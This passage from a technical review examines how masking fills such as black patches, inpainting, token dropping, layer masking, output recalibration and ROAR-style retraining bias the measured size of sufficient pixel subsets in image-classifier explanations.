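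The studies chose pictures and cut-offs differently, so the scores can't be compared between rows, though the last column can be, roughly. Only FIDO searched for regions that preserve the class. Its large improvement may partly reflect a weakness of the metric, because one stray pixel in a corner stretches the rectangle across the whole picture. Chang and colleagues found that blur, noise and the average colour produced more stray pixels, and that masks made with the better inpainter had the smallest share of their pixels outside the object. The 54 per cent therefore reflects how concentrated the pixels were more than how many there were.

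They also removed pixels from 1,533 photographs, most important first, filled the gaps with the better inpainter and counted how many removals it took to lower the class score by a given amount. Masks learned with an inpainter needed the fewest. They acknowledge that using the same inpainter in the test may favour the masks made with it, although masks made with the local average or the other inpainter also beat those made with simpler fills. This count is for the deletion game, so it doesn't show how many pixels are sufficient.

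The older results also depend on an old inpainter, DeepFill. Lindl and colleagues compared masked pictures with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the distribution of a network's internal activations differs between two sets of images. The distance was 30.5 when LIME filled patches with their average colour, 56.5 with DeepFill and 6.7 with LaMa. By this measure, DeepFill's pictures were further from real photographs than pictures with flat patches of colour.

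### Insertion, deletion and eleven fills

Researchers commonly test rankings of pixels with two scores that are closely related to subset size. Let an attribution method rank the d features of a picture from most to least important. Then

Deletion = Σ_{i=1..d} f(picture with the top i features removed)

Insertion = Σ_{i=1..d} f(picture with only the top i features kept)

A good ranking should give a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The terms of the insertion score are the confidences as features are added back to an input of pure fill. The measured size for a given ranking is the first i at which that confidence reaches τ.

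Picard and colleagues tested the deletion and insertion scores with eleven fills: black, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the average and the median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the picture, two ways of shuffling its pixels and two ways of scrambling its frequency components. They did not test blur or inpainting. They computed more than 20,000 explanations for two networks, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The deletion rankings of the attribution methods varied greatly with the fill. The insertion rankings were more consistent on the ResNet50, though less so on the transformer.

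They argue that this consistency is misleading. At each step they measured how far the picture was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from pictures far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. Insertion may therefore mainly give high scores to rankings that quickly make the picture resemble the training data again. The problem should be worse for small sufficient subsets, which lie at the beginning of the insertion curve.

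Picard and colleagues treat a drop in the network's class scores as removal of information, but the fills that lowered those scores most also pushed images furthest from the training data. Most of the eight fills they tried were also not neutral, since the ResNet50 confidently predicted a class for images made only of fill.

Two propositions show that rankings depend on the fill even when the model is a weighted sum. In the first, the fill is zero, so removing feature i lowers the score by w_i x_i, and removing the features with the largest w_i x_i first gives the lowest deletion score. Integrated gradients and several other methods produce that order. In the second, removing a feature means adding random noise between 0 and 1 to it. This changes the score by w_i/2 on average, whatever x_i is, so the best order depends only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that ranking by the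 weights, largest first, is optimal. That order seems to be reversed, because positive noise on a large positive weight raises the score, so starting with the smallest weights gives the lowest deletion score. Even with this correction, the best order changes with the fill, as they argue.

Adding noise in this way doesn't remove anything, and it can reduce the measured size to zero. In the four-feature example, adding noise to every feature raises the average score from 8 to 12, so the empty set is sufficient.

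Picard and colleagues conclude that a fill should depend on the model but not on the picture. To make one, they search for an image that leaves the network's second-to-last layer with no activity:

minimise ‖h(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖² over φ

Here h is the output of that layer, r is the average strength of each spatial frequency in the dataset, φ is the phases the search may adjust, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies into pixels. If the search succeeds, the final layer receives only zeros and its output comes from its fixed bias terms. The resulting images differ greatly between networks.

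This fill had a better trade-off than the other eleven. Part of that advantage comes from how familiarity was measured. The measure uses the network's own activations, where an image with zero activity is at most as far from the training data as the least active training image is from zero. The fill should still be useful for measuring subset size. An image made only of fill would give little support to any class, so the kept pixels would have to supply nearly all the evidence. That would correct sizes that are too small because the fill supports the class, but it guarantees nothing about images that are part fill and part original.

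### Consistent rankings and inconsistent sizes

Blücher and colleagues looked for a way to make rankings agree across fills. They tested 40 set-ups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five fills (the average colour, pixels from a random training picture, a colour from the same picture, interpolation and a diffusion model) with four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of attribution methods when the most important patches were replaced first, and 23 when the least important were replaced first. Subtracting the most-important-first score from the least-important-first score, a measure they call the symmetric relevance gain, reduced the number of rankings to seven.

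When Picard and colleagues repeated the exercise with ten of their fills and 12 attribution methods, the combined score was as unstable as insertion and deletion. They think the earlier study lacked fills that remove a lot of information. That is plausible, but their own test didn't include interpolation or diffusion, and the two sets of fills share little besides the average colour. The combined score seems to help when the fills leave pictures fairly recognisable, but there is no good evidence that it helps with other fills.

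The more basic disagreement is over how to interpret high confidence after removal. Blücher and colleagues remove random patches and average the confidence in the original class over all amounts of removal, from none of the image to all of it. They call a fill reliable when this average is high, because the network can still use the remaining pixels. Picard and colleagues would interpret high confidence as a sign that the fill failed to remove information. Both interpretations can be correct for subset sizes, because a fill should leave confidence high when the kept pixels show the object and low when they don't. An average over random patches mixes these two cases.

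Agarwal and Nguyen's experiments come closer to separating them. Sliding a 53-by-53 patch over parts of the picture outside the object changed the class probability by an average of 0.09 when the patch was grey and 0.04 when it was inpainted. When the bird itself was removed, the classifier gave fewer correct answers with inpainting than with grey. Inpainting therefore did better in both cases, at least when most of the picture stayed in place. Blücher and colleagues report that their diffusion fill gave results close to those of a vision transformer run without the removed patches, a method that involves no invented content. Neither finding covers pictures with 95 per cent of their pixels missing.

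Blücher and colleagues' average also gives a rough idea of how much the fill affects subset size. If confidence falls steadily as patches disappear, the average equals the share of the picture that one can remove before confidence drops to a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Changing the fill typically shifted this average by 0.188, or about 19 per cent of the picture. Changing the number of patches shifted it by 0.074, the network by 0.055 and the shape of the patches by 0.037. These figures are for randomly chosen patches. A careful search would find much smaller subsets, so changing the fill may shift their size by fewer percentage points.

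The symmetric relevance gain doesn't remove this effect. It makes rankings comparable by cancelling the overall height of the confidence curve, but the measured size still depends on that height, because the height affects where the curve crosses τ. Two fills can therefore produce the same pixel ranking but different sufficient subset sizes.

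## How image networks react to masked inputs they were not trained on

Masking part of a photograph can lower a network's confidence for two reasons. The removed pixels may have shown something the network relies on, such as a bird's beak. The masked picture may also be unlike anything in the training data, so that the network responds to the fill as if it were part of the scene. If F(x, S) is the confidence that the kept pixels alone would justify, the change in confidence is the sum of both effects:

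f(x_S) − f(x) = [F(x, S) − f(x)] + [f(x_S) − F(x, S)]

The bracket with f(x) represents the lost information, and the bracket with f(x_S) represents the reaction to an unfamiliar image. Nobody can measure either directly, because F depends on the method chosen to remove pixels. But an experiment can hold the lost information constant by hiding the same area in different ways.

In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) covered parts of photographs of 196 kinds of car with flat grey or with cut-outs of foliage, smoke and rubble. Their network was built on DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels, and they had trained it only on uncovered cars. Foliage and rubble reduced its accuracy far more than the same amount of grey, and often drew its attention from the car to the covering. The smaller effect of grey doesn't make it neutral. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation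 Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that when a network's output falls as pixels disappear, both the lost information and the unfamiliarity of the masked input contribute.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly image networks react to a fill in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the patches one after another. They compared two networks of similar size. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the picture, they painted the removed patches black. ViT-S, a vision transformer, processes a picture as a set of patches, so they could leave the removed ones out.

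On intact photographs, ResNet-50 predicted the thousand classes about equally often. With half the patches black, its predictions shifted heavily towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. This is missingness bias, a systematic shift in predictions caused by how removed features are represented. ViT-S showed no such shift. For a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

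Lost information can't explain most of the change in ResNet-50's predictions, because they changed quickly even when the least important patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly unrelated to its original ones, while ViT-S's stayed close in meaning.

The bias also appeared in four other convolutional networks and with other fills. The average colour, a random colour for each picture and a random colour for each pixel all gave results much like black. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias, though blur also leaves some of the content in place. Blücher and colleagues likewise found that simple fills became less reliable as patches got smaller, down to about ten pixels each. If that trend continues at smaller sizes, the bias should be severe for backward selection on single pixels.

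Missingness bias also affects which patches an explanation selects. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and found that the top patches for any two colours overlapped little more than random selections would. They also tried Fong and Vedaldi's search for a minimal mask and found that blacking out the patches it selected changed the network's answers no faster than blacking out random ones. The search may still have found the right patches, because blacking out almost any patches can change this network's answer.

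The bias also occurs outside convolutional networks and odd classes such as "maze". Sridhar, Xue and Wong (*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, 2026) fine-tuned a larger vision transformer, ViT-B/16, to detect tumours in brain scans. Black patches pushed its predictions towards "healthy", even when the tumour remained visible. A sufficient subset for "tumour" would therefore come out too large, and one for "healthy" too small.

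They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after masking:

bias = Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / p_k)

Here p_k is the share of intact inputs that the network assigns to class k, and q_k is the same share for masked inputs. If the network classifies half of the intact scans as healthy but 90 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. A score of zero means only that the class totals match, since masking could change many individual answers in ways that cancel out. A positive score can also partly reflect lost information, because "healthy" is a reasonable answer when a black patch covers the tumour.

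### Dropping tokens instead of painting over them

A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept a set of tokens of any size, so one can delete the tokens of removed patches and run the network on the rest. No fill is needed. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) gets the same result by changing the attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to the others:

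weight of token j = exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k)

Setting a_j to a very large negative number makes the weight of token j practically zero, and the weights of the remaining tokens grow in proportion.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for both networks, ViT-S was still much steadier than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens instead made it even steadier. They trained both networks with the same basic data augmentation, so the architecture probably accounts for much of the difference.

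If a network has always received 196 tokens, discarding all but ten gives it an out-of-distribution input. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that one can discard tokens without causing missingness bias, which therefore seems too strong. In one of Sridhar and colleagues' three medical image datasets, the bias was 0.170 with black patches and still 0.150 with attention masking. Their transformer differed from ViT-S in size, training and task, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

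Token dropping removes whole patches of 256 pixels, each about half a per cent of the picture, so the resulting subset sizes aren't comparable with counts of scattered pixels. If a region to be removed covers only part of a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch, which removes slightly more than intended.

### False edges at the mask boundary

Convolutional networks need a complete grid of values, so masked pixels must be filled, and the networks' filters respond to the boundary between kept and filled pixels. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives zero everywhere on a row of pixels with the values 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8. If we mask the last three pixels with 0, the filter gives 0, 0, −8, 0, 0, a response to a sharp edge that the original picture doesn't contain. A fill of 5 reduces the false response to −3. Later layers combine such responses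 into shapes, and a regular grid of black squares has many of the same edges and corners as a crossword.

The problem is worse when the kept pixels are scattered. A 3-by-3 filter centred inside a kept 16-by-16 patch covers only kept pixels in 77 per cent of positions. If instead 5 per cent of all pixels are kept at random, the chance that a given 3-by-3 window contains only kept pixels is 0.05^9, or about two in a trillion. About 37 per cent of windows mix kept pixels with fill, so practically everything the network receives from the kept pixels comes with false edges.

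One possible remedy is to fade the fill in gradually. Pihlgren and Främling, in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024), tested two kinds of soft-edged mask on three convolutional networks and found little difference between them. They did not compare soft edges with hard ones, so their results don't show how much fading helps. Fading would also make subset size harder to define, because a half-faded pixel is neither kept nor removed.

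### Layer masking

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, a three-part method for running an existing convolutional network on the kept region alone, without retraining it.

1. Neighbour padding. Before each convolution, give every removed cell that touches the kept region the average value of its kept neighbours. Repeat this outwards until the padding is as wide as the filter. The filter then meets a smooth continuation at the boundary, not a sudden jump.
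2. Passing the mask forward. Apply the convolution, then compute a new mask for its output. An output cell counts as kept if its window contained at least one kept cell. Discard the other outputs, and pad again before the next convolution.
3. Rescaling. Near its end, the network averages each grid of activations into a single number. Set the removed cells to zero and divide this average by the share of cells that count as kept.

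The rule for the new mask counts windows that lie only partly inside the kept region, because otherwise each 3-by-3 filter would shrink a 16-by-16 patch by two cells in both height and width, leaving nothing after eight layers. The rescaling corrects for empty cells. If 10 of 49 cells remain, each with an activation of 2, the plain average is about 0.41, and dividing it by 10/49 restores the value of 2.

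Balasubramanian and Feizi removed more and more of each ImageNet picture and plotted ResNet-50's accuracy. The area under this curve is roughly the average accuracy over all amounts of removal. For 16-by-16 patches, the areas were:

| Order of removal | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most important first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least important first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

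With black or grey patches, removing random parts of the picture did more damage than removing the most important parts first. If the damage came only from lost information, the opposite would happen. Balasubramanian and Feizi think this happens because scattered patches look like a maze, while the important patches tend to lie together and leave a single hole. With layer masking, removing the most important parts first does more damage, as expected, which is good evidence that layer masking removes much of the network's reaction to the fill.

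Nearly all of layer masking's improvement over grey depended on smoothing the false edges at the mask boundary. Averaged over several kinds of segments and all three orders, the area was 0.440 for grey and 0.560 for layer masking, but the latter fell to 0.450 when zeros replaced neighbour padding and the rest of the method stayed the same. Partial convolution, a related technique from inpainting, gives extra weight to outputs at the boundary. With random patches, it reached only 0.192, barely better than black. Layer masking has less effect in some other settings, and it did no better than grey when irregular segments were removed at random from the input images of DenseNet, another convolutional network.

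Layer masking also makes assumptions about the removed cells, since dividing by the share of kept cells is equivalent to giving every removed cell the average activation of the kept ones. A small piece of fur can then produce as strong a response as a picture full of fur, which could make a sufficient subset too small.

The generous mask rule matters more for scattered pixels. ResNet-50's first filters are 7 by 7 pixels, so if a random 5 per cent of the pixels are kept, about 92 per cent of the first layer's outputs count as kept. The method then works largely like interpolation between the kept pixels, which can restore missing evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested patches and segments but not single pixels. The method also has no defined output for a fully masked picture, because the last step would divide by zero. One therefore can't check whether the network gives an uninformative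 answer when nothing is kept.

### How far the bias shifts the size

Balasubramanian and Feizi also recorded how often ResNet-50 kept its original prediction. Suppose that each picture keeps its class up to some point and then loses it for good. The area under this curve is then the average share of the picture that one can remove at random before the class changes, and the rest is the share that must stay. They ran the same test on a ResNet-50 whose training had included pictures with grey patches. Converted in this way, their results are:

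| Way of removing random patches | Share needed, standard ResNet-50 | Share needed, ResNet-50 trained with grey patches |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 81% | 33% |
| Grey | 75% | 25% |
| Layer masking | 39% | 38% |

Compared with layer masking, black or grey fill roughly doubles the share of the picture that the standard network appears to need. The two networks' shares are very different under grey fill, at 75 and 25 per cent, but almost the same under layer masking, so most of the difference under grey probably comes from how the networks react to grey. These shares are for randomly chosen patches, and a search would find much smaller subsets. The bias might matter less for those subsets, because a search can avoid patterns that resemble a maze, or more, because a larger part of the picture is filled.

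Both errors described earlier for constant fills occur in ResNet-50. With black masking, ResNet-50 often mistook the prairie grouse, a brown bird, for the black grouse. It also confused the bee-eater, a colourful bird, with a kite or a vulture. Subsets for the prairie grouse and the bee-eater would therefore be too large. Oversized subsets are probably the more common error for ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, because few classes look like a grid of dark squares.

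Sufficient input subsets for sunglasses and obelisks would be too small when the masked pixels are filled with black or grey. Sunglasses are often black and obelisks are often grey, and ResNet-50 recognised both more often than it should have when black or grey covered the object. The outline of the covered area also helped ResNet-50 recognise them, which is a separate problem from the fill colour. By the same reasoning, a network should need very few pixels from a photograph of a real crossword to recognise it when the rest is filled with black.

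### Training with masked patches

Training a network on masked pictures makes them less unfamiliar to it. Jain and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 with half the patches of each picture blacked out at random, and its predictions were much steadier under masking than those of a normally trained one. The same treatment made little difference to the steadiness of ViT-S with dropped tokens. They concluded that researchers can study the original transformer without training a substitute.

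Some networks have already been trained on masked inputs, because masking patches is a common form of data augmentation (random changes to training pictures that help a network generalise). Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50 that differed only in their training. The standard version lost confidence quickly as patches of the average colour replaced the picture, but the version trained with heavy augmentation remained confident in the correct class even when these patches covered most of the picture. Studies that compare subset sizes across networks should therefore report the augmentation as well as the architecture.

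The benefit of training on masked pictures depends on the fill colour and the amount of masking. When irregular segments were removed at random, the network trained on grey patches had an average accuracy of 0.687 with grey fill and 0.498 with black. Gijzen and colleagues trained eleven versions of their car classifier, each with grey covering up to a different maximum share of the picture, from 0 to 100 per cent. Each version did best on test pictures with an amount of grey close to its own maximum, so their system estimates how much of a picture is hidden and chooses a version to match.

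That design is sensible for recognising half-hidden cars, but it would cause problems in a search for sufficient subsets. Backward selection masks an intact picture until only fill remains, and a single augmented network would suit only part of that range. If the search switched networks partway, the switch itself could move the confidence across the threshold, even if the added pixel contributed little. Augmentation also doesn't prevent a network from using the outline of the mask.

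### Recalibrating the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its outputs. A classifier produces a raw score for each class and then converts these scores into probabilities. Their method, MCal, inserts a linear correction before the conversion:

corrected scores = Wz + b

Here z is the list of raw scores, W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the network's original prediction on the intact one. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. They recommend a separate correction for each amount of masking.

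MCal reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009 in the medical dataset where attention masking reduced it only to 0.150. Retraining left a bias of between 0.0007 and 0.027 across the three image datasets. MCal did not reduce accuracy on intact inputs. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs rather than a deep flaw in what the network has learned.

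This is convincing for the overall skew towards one class, but a linear correction can't recover information missing from the raw scores. If a masked cat and a masked car produce identical raw scores, their corrected scores will also be identical.

Suppose a two-class network outputs a single score, the log-odds of "tumour", and black patches lower it by 2 on average. Adding 2 back to correct for this has the same effect as lowering the threshold for "tumour" by 2. If the threshold is a confidence of 0.7, or log-odds of about 0.85, the uncorrected score only has to reach −1.15, a confidence of 0.24. Subsets for "tumour" therefore become smaller and subsets for "healthy" become larger, as they should if the average shift is right for the masks being used.

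That condition may fail in a search, because Sridhar and colleagues fit MCal to random masks, while backward selection chooses masks that keep the confidence high. The bias probably affects these masks less, so the average correction would overcompensate and make the subsets too small. Using a separate correction for each amount of masking also brings back the problem of the classifier changing during the search.

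MCal might help most when the input is fully masked. All such inputs have the same scores, so the best correction gives each class the probability with which the network predicts it on intact data. That would be a reasonable default, but the image experiments covered only medical datasets and stopped at 15/16 masked. For ImageNet's thousand classes, W and b would contain about a million parameters, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that so many can overfit unless one restricts W or has enough data.

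## Retraining the model on masked inputs

Training a model on masked inputs before measuring subset size is a more thorough remedy than recalibration. The best-known scheme of this kind is ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced as a test of attribution methods.

### The ROAR procedure

1. Train a network on the original images, then use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
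2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the modified training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, with five new networks for each share.

A faster drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. A reverse version, keep-and-retrain, keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the others, which is closer to a search for sufficient subsets. Neither version gives the size of a sufficient subset for a single picture, but one can look for the smallest share of pixels at which the retrained network reaches a chosen accuracy.

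A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 76.68 per cent of intact test pictures correctly. When Hooker and colleagues replaced 90 per cent of the pixels, chosen at random rather than by an attribution method, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but new networks trained on such pictures reached 63.53 per cent. A random tenth of the pixels was therefore enough for the new networks to classify most pictures correctly. Since most of the information the original network needed was still in the pictures, lost information can't explain its drop in accuracy.

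Keep-and-retrain hardly distinguished between attribution methods. That is unsurprising if random pixels already preserve most of the accuracy.

### What retraining fixes and what it changes

Hooker and colleagues argue that a fill is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it as uninformative. Retraining makes the choice of fill matter less. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, 2021) ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and got the same results whether they replaced pixels with random noise or zeros.

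The drawback is that the new network isn't the one whose decisions needed explaining. A toy test in the ROAR paper, intended to show why retraining is necessary, also illustrates this problem. Each example has 16 features:

x = a z/10 + d η + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is positive. Only the first four features contain the signal z, because the other entries of the vector a are zero. The random disturbance η affects all 16 features, by amounts given in d, and ε is separate noise for each feature. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contain no signal. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until those 12 were gone. Without retraining, it fell quickly, which they treat as misleading.

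But the original model did use those 12 features. They measure η, which the model needs to subtract from the four features that contain the signal. The least-squares weights are approximately proportional to

a_i − d_i × (a·d)/(d·d)

For the last 12 features, a_i is zero but the weight generally isn't. The original model uses these features to help cancel the disturbance η, so removing them lowers its accuracy. A retrained model can cancel η using only the first four features, because they mix z and η in different proportions. Retraining correctly shows that four features are enough to predict the label, even though the original model needed more.

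The effect is even simpler with duplicate features. Suppose two features are both 1 when the answer is "yes" and both 0 when it is "no", and the two answers are equally common. The original model's confidence in "yes" is (x_1 + x_2)/2, and the model answers "yes" when this confidence is at least 0.8. Masking replaces a feature with its average value, 0.5.

| Features removed | Accuracy of the original model | Accuracy after retraining |
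|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 50% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

When one of the two duplicate features is removed from a "yes" input, the original model's confidence is only 0.75, so its sufficient subset has to include both. A retrained model learns to rely on the remaining copy, so it needs only one. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often near-duplicates, so for many ordinary pictures retraining should give smaller subsets than the original network needs.

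Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can keep accuracy high after part of the input is removed. They suggest testing with several different shares of the input removed, because accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the redundant information is gone. This can reveal a group of duplicates, but not whether the original network used one or all of them.

Retraining can also make subsets larger if the original model treated the fill as evidence for the class. After training on pictures with black patches, a network should no longer treat black squares as evidence of a crossword, so a sufficient subset would have to include more pixels from a real crossword. For ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, retraining seems to shrink subsets much more often than it enlarges them, as in Balasubramanian and Feizi's test with grey patches.

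### Comparing the top of a ranking with the bottom

Shah and colleagues turned keep-and-retrain into a measure called DiffROAR. They trained one set of networks on only the top-ranked pixels and another on the same number of bottom-ranked pixels, then subtracted the second set's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking should score about zero. They ranked pixels by the input gradient, which measures how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel.

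For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when fewer than about 40 per cent of the pixels remained. The pixels with the smallest gradients were therefore more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (tiny changes designed to cause errors) had positive scores.

Without retraining, the results depended on the architecture. The ResNets showed much the same pattern as before, but gradient rankings looked good for both ordinary and adversarially trained versions of simple fully connected networks. With retraining, the ordinary fully connected network's gradient ranking did no better than a random one on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Shah and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to differences in how far masking moves inputs from the training data, especially when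 few pixels remain. A search for a small sufficient subset ends with such heavily masked inputs.

They also state that all such tests assume a retrained model learns the same features as the original. Studies of networks with the same architecture partly support this assumption, but it doesn't hold in general. They describe a dataset in which every feature is negative for one class and positive for the other. No feature is more informative than any other, so retraining can't help to rank them. A retrained model would need only one of them, however many the original used.

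### Better scores from less informative maps

A deeper objection is that a good ROAR score needn't mean that a ranking reflects the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper first posted in 2023, base this argument on the data processing inequality. This theorem states that processing a signal, without any further access to its source, can't add information about the source. For an attribution map A and a processed version Ã,

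I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Z is the model and the attribution method, X is the picture, and I is the amount of information the map provides about Z once X is known. Blurring a map therefore can't make it more informative about the model. If blurring improves the ROAR score, the improvement must come from something other than added information about the model.

Their counterexample has two independent random bits, and the label equals the first. Depending on the model, the map ranks either bit 1 or bit 2 on top, each half the time. Once the top-ranked bit is removed, the best possible retrained model is right 75 per cent of the time. If the map instead always ranks bit 1 on top, accuracy falls to 50 per cent, the best possible ROAR score, even though the map no longer depends on the model. The example is artificial, because a model that relied on bit 2 would only be guessing, but altering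 the maps also improved ROAR scores for real networks. Song and colleagues smoothed attribution maps for three image datasets with a slight Gaussian blur, and the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Taking the maximum over neighbouring pixels improved it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant meant to reduce mask leakage.

They also compared two kinds of random removal on photographs of 200 bird species. With half the pixels removed, retrained networks were right 71 per cent of the time when the removed pixels were scattered and 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. With 90 per cent removed, the figures were 62 and 5 per cent. Much of the gap is probably because scattered removal leaves a nearly identical neighbour for almost every lost pixel. A rectangle covering 90 per cent of a picture also leaves only the edges, which rarely contain much of the bird. The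 number of pixels a retrained network needs therefore depends heavily on whether they are scattered or adjacent, so sizes measured with different mask shapes aren't comparable.

### Moving features instead of erasing them

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, trace ROAR's trouble with redundancy to the way it removes each feature either completely or not at all. As long as one useful feature is intact, a retrained model can use it, so accuracy falls only when all of them are gone. They generated two classes of points with 64 features, one class centred on 1 in every feature and the other on −1. They then added more and more random noise to a nearly correct attribution, and the ROAR results barely changed. A single feature is enough to classify over 96 per cent of these points correctly, so the order in which the others are removed hardly matters.

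GOAR treats an attribution as a direction v and moves the whole input against it, from x to x − v. A retrained network could learn to recognise traces of this subtraction, so a diffusion model adds a little noise to the result and then removes it to make the input more realistic. Park and colleagues then retrain the network and count the examples it has misclassified at any shift strength tested so far. On Adult, a standard tabular dataset, they compared the results with the known weights of a simple model. GOAR's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with how well each attribution identified the most important features, while ROAR's had a correlation of −0.75.

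This is a better test of attributions, at least on such data, but it can't measure a sufficient subset because it changes every feature a little instead of keeping some intact. Park and colleagues also point out that ROAR's results depend on the choice of coordinates. Subset size does too. If we rotated the 64-feature data so that one axis ran from one class centre to the other, a model that had used all 64 features would need only one coordinate. Park and colleagues accept that pixels are reasonable coordinates when the question is about individual pixels, as it is when we count them.

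### Training the original model a little further

One can fine-tune the original network (train it further) on images with small random masks, instead of retraining it from random weights. The masks don't depend on the image's content or on an attribution method, so the network can't learn the class from their shape, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to test every method.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divided each image into 16 patches and fine-tuned the model with one random patch deleted in half of the training images. They then deleted each patch in turn, recorded how far the score of the correct class fell, and compared these drops with the attribution map. Fine-tuning slightly improved a ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images, from 76.12 to 76.92 per cent. Deleting the most damaging patch in each image reduced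 accuracy to 41.94 per cent before fine-tuning and to 53.97 per cent after it, so the loss shrank by about a third, from 34 to 23 percentage points. Part of this improvement presumably came from a weaker reaction to the fill, and the rest may have come from the network learning to rely on other patches.

By this measure, fine-tuning reduces how much of the image the network needs. But the measure can't give the size of a small sufficient subset, because the network was trained on images with at most one patch missing. With 15 of the 16 patches removed, the input would again be out-of-distribution.

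In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the model on inputs with up to 10 per cent randomly masked, and never remove more than that during the test. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, masking 10 per cent of the pixels cut accuracy from 73 to 42 per cent before fine-tuning and had almost no effect afterwards. To compare tests of attribution methods, they added known amounts of noise to good attribution maps, so they knew the correct ranking. F-Fidelity usually recovered that ranking, but ROAR ranked the noisier maps as better on CIFAR-100 when the maps came from Grad-CAM, a common attribution method. A simple preference for smooth maps does not easily explain this result, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that mask leakage or poor convergence during retraining may be the cause.

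F-Fidelity also gives an estimate of explanation size. Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, of which 300 matter equally, and the attribution ranks those 300 first. For each number of top-ranked pixels, the method removes a random half of them, but never more than 100:

| Top-ranked pixels considered | Pixels removed | Important pixels removed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
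| 300 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 75 |
| 600 | 100 | 50 |

The loss of accuracy rises, stays level and then shrinks once unimportant pixels dilute the selection. It begins to shrink at 300 pixels, the true number of important pixels. If only 100 pixels mattered, the loss would level off at 100 and begin to shrink at 200, so the start of the level stretch would mark the size. Repeating the test with a different limit on removal shows which end marks the size, because that end stays fixed while the other moves. Zheng and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised groups of equally important features. They also tested it on coloured handwritten digits that filled between 10 and 25 per cent of the picture. The curves were smoother than in theory, but the digit's share of the picture could still be recognised from them.

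This number counts all the pixels that matter, whereas a sufficient subset needs only enough of them to keep the decision. If a network can recognise a digit from a quarter of its strokes, F-Fidelity should still return roughly the whole digit, about four times as many pixels as the sufficient subset.

### The cost of each scheme

| Scheme | Training needed | Reported cost | Effect on measured size |
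|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR and keep-and-retrain | New networks for every ranking and every share | About 2,700 ResNet-50s for 18 rankings on three datasets | Usually smaller, especially with duplicate features |
| DiffROAR | New networks for the top and bottom of every ranking, at every share | Five runs for each result | As for ROAR |
| GOAR | New networks for every attribution method and strength of shift | 3 to 4 minutes to project CIFAR-10 once, plus retraining | Gives no subset |
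| In-domain single deletion | One fine-tuning per network | About 7 hours for a ResNet-50 | Probably smaller, but tested only for one missing patch |
| F-Fidelity | One fine-tuning per network | 49 minutes on Tiny ImageNet, then about 9 minutes per attribution method | Larger, because it counts every important feature |

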